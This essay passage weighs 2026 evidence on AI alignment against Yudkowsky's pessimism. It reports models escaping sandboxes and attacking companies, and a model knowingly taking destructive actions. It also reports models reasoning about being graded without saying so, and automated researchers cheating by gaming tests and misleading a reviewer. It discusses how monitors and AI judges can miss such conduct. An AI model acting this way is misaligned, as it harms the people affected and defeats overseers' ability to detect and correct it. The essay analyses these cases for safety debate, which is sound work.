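The error was mostly good news for safety, because people can read much of a language model's reasoning. *AI 2027*, a forecast in which an AI deceives its makers, concedes that if the first AIs to automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story will be "more optimistic". S.K., a pseudonymous critic of optimists about AI, quotes this concession but points to arguments that AIs that think this way may never be able to automate AI research.

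This advantage shows signs of shrinking. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5, a model it released in June 2026, it found that the model's written reasoning was denser, more laden with jargon and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. If the trend continues, AI systems could lose the readable reasoning that made Yudkowsky's mistake reassuring.

### Looking inside the models

Interpretability researchers try to work out what an AI is doing from its internal numbers. Yudkowsky thought Chris Olah, one of the field's leading researchers, was doing exceptional work but would get "far too little done far too late". He expected that researchers facing a dangerous AGI would still be showing each other interesting patterns "in layer 47" when they needed to know whether it was plotting to kill them.

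Researchers can now learn some of what a model is thinking, which is what Yudkowsky wanted to know. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic also found that the model often reasoned about being graded and didn't always write this down.

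They don't yet answer his question, though. Anthropic was examining behaviour it had already noticed, and it is harder to find a bad intention in a model that is behaving well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that knows it is being tested could behave well for that reason alone.

Knowledge of a model's internals has also become useful in training. Automated researchers have adjusted a model's internal state as it writes so that it flatters people less, which produced cleaner training examples. They have also edited an internal feature that controls whether a model refuses a request, to make models resist manipulation. These results show that Yudkowsky was too gloomy about the usefulness of the field. His claim that it would be too late can't be judged until somebody builds the AI he was worried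 about.

### Automated researchers

Yudkowsky's most important technical claim was that restraints trained into a weak AI wouldn't generalise as well as its abilities. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment of that year, which tested whether AI agents could invent training methods that make other models behave better.

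The researchers chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, power seeking, privacy violations and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each, they selected a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters and three to five public tests. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. The agents could see one another's scores and build on the best ideas.

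Several rules made cheating harder. Agents couldn't see the test questions or train the small model on a stronger model's answers. Another AI read the agents' code before it ran. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the small model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

They scored a method on each test by how much of the distance to a perfect score it covered:

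gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 40 to 85 percent has closed 75 percent of the gap to 100. Chen and colleagues combined the test results with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 90, 90 and 10 percent of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 63 percent but a geometric mean of 43 percent.

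The agents improved all ten behaviours. According to a summary by Anthropic, they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap and averaged 85 percent on deception. In every case, the leading method also helped on a test the agents had not been told about. The chosen methods also mostly did well in Petri, a tool that uses simulated conversations to provoke bad behaviour from a model.

Chen and colleagues gave 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours the humans tried, after about 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans had one attempt while the agents' result was the best of about 150. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150, so a company can afford many agent attempts.

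The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues trained each larger model afresh with the same method, so this doesn't show that restraints survive when an AI becomes more capable. Yudkowsky's example of an AI taught that 2 + 2 = 5 was about a system that grows more capable *without* being retrained. He could accept all of the study's results and still expect the restraint to fail.

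In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap using about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, had closed 72 percent. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that each generation of AI can help align the next. But Opus 4.8 was barely more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to Sonnet 5's 156 on an index of general capability.

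On Anthropic's website, the study is called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's own title is more modest because it includes the word "well-characterized". It is also more accurate, since the agents need a test to improve their scores on, and nobody has a test for an undiscovered failure.

### Mistakes nobody notices

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) worry about the tasks that Chen and colleagues left out. They imagine each generation of AI doing the research needed to align the next. This could fail because the AI sabotages the work, or because nobody finds a solution. They focus on a third danger, which is that the research looks convincing but contains serious mistakes that neither people nor AIs have caught. A company would then release a misaligned system, confident that it was safe.

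They think this is likely because important parts of alignment research have no clear test of success. A summary by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives four reasons why AI could make the problem worse than it is with human researchers:

- Training and selection remove the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are those that reviewers tend to miss.
- AI makes mistakes that don't look like human ones.
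- AI may offer arguments that people can't evaluate.
- Copies of similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them means less.

Chen and colleagues cite this work and mostly agree with it. They chose problems with public tests partly because those are safer to automate, so the two papers don't contradict each other. Someone's view of the pessimists' model will depend on which kind of problem they think decides whether people survive. In 2021 an anonymous participant told Yudkowsky that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. He replied that he expected to face a lethal AI "while standing on top of a whole bunch of papers" about small problems. Chen and colleagues have made small problems much easier to solve, which matters a great deal if the participant was right but very little if Yudkowsky was.

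### What a "low" risk means

In September 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Opus 5.5 as "low". The model got the best score so far on the company's largest alignment test, which uses thousands of simulated situations. It was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed its limits.

"Low" was a higher risk rating than the one a few months earlier. In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had described the risk from an earlier model, Fable 5, as "very low". The August *Risk Report* mainly covers Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with looser safeguards, and a model known only as Model 2. The higher rating may therefore partly reflect Model 2, but one wouldn't expect it if alignment were simply getting easier.

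Anthropic considers a severe and pervasive hidden misalignment "very unlikely", based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the particular training it used, and its test results. It thinks each of these reasons alone makes such misalignment only unlikely or somewhat unlikely. Four moderate reasons can make a strong case, but only if they don't all fail together. A model clever enough to recognise tests and hide its aims would weaken at least the evidence from earlier models and from tests. Pessimists who call doom overdetermined have a similar problem, because their separate reasons for expecting it could also fail together.

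The company acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". That is close to what Yudkowsky predicts, so a pessimist can accept an existing model's rating and reject any forecast based on it. Someone with a p(doom) of 99 percent can consistently believe that this year's systems pose very little risk.

Outside checks on the rating are still limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their work "relatively lightweight" because they had only the internal report to go on. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future.

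A critic of an earlier Anthropic card pointed out that the company uses AI models to judge its AI models, and that the judges are very similar to the systems they judge. If they share a blind spot, thousands of simulated situations won't reveal it, and better access alone wouldn't solve the problem.

### Behaviour nobody asked for

The worst evidence of 2026 came from outside the tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and another OpenAI model escaped in September. Anthropic's models had also broken out of their isolated environments and attacked real companies. Anthropic described these incidents itself, and Punto Informatico's *Claude Opus 5.5 non attaccherà nessuna azienda* mentions them.

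These incidents count against the idea that today's training reliably keeps capable agents within bounds, but they don't show that the agents had hidden long-term goals. An agent that breaks rules to finish its task is dangerous, but it may stop once the task is done, while a system that seeks power for its own ends would keep going.

Chen and colleagues found milder misbehaviour among their automated researchers. Of 1,601 research attempts, 39 (2.4 percent) involved cheating, sometimes of more than one kind. In 26 the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, in ten it created training data that imitated the tests, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the 39 became a method that the researchers reported. Because the agents often described what they were doing in their own reasoning, Anthropic expected that its monitor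 had caught most of the cheating, but it warned that this might not be true of future models.

The anonymous participant who expected designers to notice manipulation early told Yudkowsky in 2021 that "there will be signs beforehand", and there have been plenty. The participant also found it plausible that developers would pay enough attention. That looks less certain, since OpenAI had another escape two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

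Developers learn from such failures. Anthropic changed its procedures before releasing Opus 5.5. In about 2,000 test scenarios, the model tried to get around its instructions 85 percent less often than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warned that the same measures might not be enough for more powerful models, according to Punto Informatico.

An 85 percent reduction is large, but running about seven times as many agents would bring total attempts back to the original number. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi argued that alignment methods are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk is rising. He thought the absence of a disaster so far was only modest evidence of safety. A few months later, he still "tentatively" agreed that the risk from Anthropic's newest model was low.

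Opus 5.5 is also an example of an AI improving in one way and getting worse in another. In tests of programming and computer use without Anthropic's additional safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company compared. That matters if the catastrophe comes from people misusing an obedient AI.

### Whether anything could count against the pessimists

Yudkowsky and Soares can explain all the good results of 2026 without changing their minds, because they expect AI to behave well while it is too weak to defeat people. In their book's online supplement, they call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because developers trained them until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that such a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence.

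They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. A clever poisoner would also seem generous, but nobody should take the idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot. Millions of people use AI in new situations every day, and they rarely if ever catch it planning to kill anyone.

S.K. replied that no existing AI could survive without people or take over the world, so it would gain nothing by trying. A friendly AI and a patient hostile one would look much the same at this stage. This answers part of the objection, but it also means years of good behaviour can't support the pessimist's theory over the optimist's.

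The pessimist in the earlier example has e at 10 percent, s_out at 50 percent and a p(doom) of about 94.5 percent. They then see that AI mostly behaves well in tests, which was 90 percent likely if their model is wrong. How much this changes their p(doom) depends on how likely they thought it was if their model is right.

| Chance of this good behaviour if the model is right | New value of e | New p(doom) |
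|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | about 94.5% |
| 80% | 11% | about 94% |
| 30% | 25% | about 87% |

Barnett and colleagues suspect that pessimists would have given a figure like 30 percent before language models existed, and have since raised it to match events. Yudkowsky's 2021 remarks don't settle this, because he already distinguished behaviour in safe training from behaviour at superhuman levels. He didn't clearly predict that systems as capable as those of 2026 would be unmanageable.

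However, pessimists can't treat bad behaviour as confirmation and good behaviour as irrelevant. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure of the theory, expects a certain kind of misbehaviour with 80 percent probability, and would become 92 percent sure on seeing it. To be consistent, they must drop to 82 percent if they don't see it. Yudkowsky and Soares list six examples of misbehaviour in their supplement, including models that blackmailed people or let someone die in invented scenarios, cheated at programming, praised Hitler, flattered users and encouraged their delusions. They wrote that these cases look "just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". If so, the theory makes predictions about current systems, and an AI that stopped doing such things should count against it.

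Barnett and colleagues object that people do all six of these things, so they are better evidence of human drives than of alien ones. S.K. answered that one chatbot became obsessed with spirals, which is uncommon in people, and that human drives aren't very reassuring given what the Nazis did. Barnett and colleagues' argument also has a problem, because people have done almost every harmful thing that an AI could do, which would make the theory of human drives very hard to refute too.

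The two sides also disagree about whether training can give an AI lasting values. Barnett and colleagues point out that evolution could adjust only human genes, while engineers can adjust every number in a neural network. They think training is more like upbringing than evolution, and that people raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably condemn it too. S.K. replied that condemning extramarital sex hasn't worked as well. Mythos 5 is an awkward example for both of them, because it had apparently learned which actions were wrong, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, but sometimes took them anyway.

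In another online discussion, a critic argued that a theory precise enough to give a 99 percent chance of doom should also give some precise predictions about what happens before then, just as someone who forecasts doom by asteroid should be able to say where in the sky to look. A defender of the pessimists answered that they had made plenty of predictions that most people rejected, for example that AGI was possible within our lifetimes and would act as a unified agent. The pessimists had made few predictions that would distinguish them from optimists who also expected such an AI but thought it would be harmless. But those optimists hadn't made any either, so neither group could use the complaint against the other.

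The defender is right that the complaint applies to both sides. But it weakens an extreme estimate more than a moderate one. If two theories predict the same events until the last day, those events can't make anyone 99 percent sure of one of them. That confidence has to come from the arguments alone, and the people making these arguments didn't foresee that the most capable AI would be a language model.

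### What would change their minds

Neither side has published a full list of observations that would change its mind, but both have mentioned some.

Barnett and colleagues want the pessimists' theory to make testable predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence, or else some specific evidence that an AI is hiding murderous aims. They would also have to reconsider if AI jumped almost instantly from being easy to control to being able to destroy humanity, because they expect a long period in between when people can find and fix problems. They compare AI in that period to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. The 2026 incidents fit this description fairly well, since the agents did real damage and people then stopped them.

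*AI 2027* says there would be more reason for hope if AI still reasoned in English that faithfully reflected its thinking when it began to automate AI research. In 2021, Yudkowsky thought two things were missing: a way to tell whether an AI is plotting, and a believable account of how thoughts that people can check could add up to powerful results they can trust. He didn't promise to lower his estimate if somebody supplied them, but it's hard to see how his argument could stay the same.

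Researchers can already run an easier test. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether their improvements last after a lot more reinforcement learning on other tasks. Researchers could train a model to be honest, reward it heavily for results in unrelated work, and then measure its honesty again. This is close to Yudkowsky's arithmetic example. If models repeatedly stayed honest as they became more capable, his claim that such restraints are only patches would look much weaker. If they repeatedly became dishonest, Barnett and colleagues would have the kind of prediction about weaker systems that they asked for.
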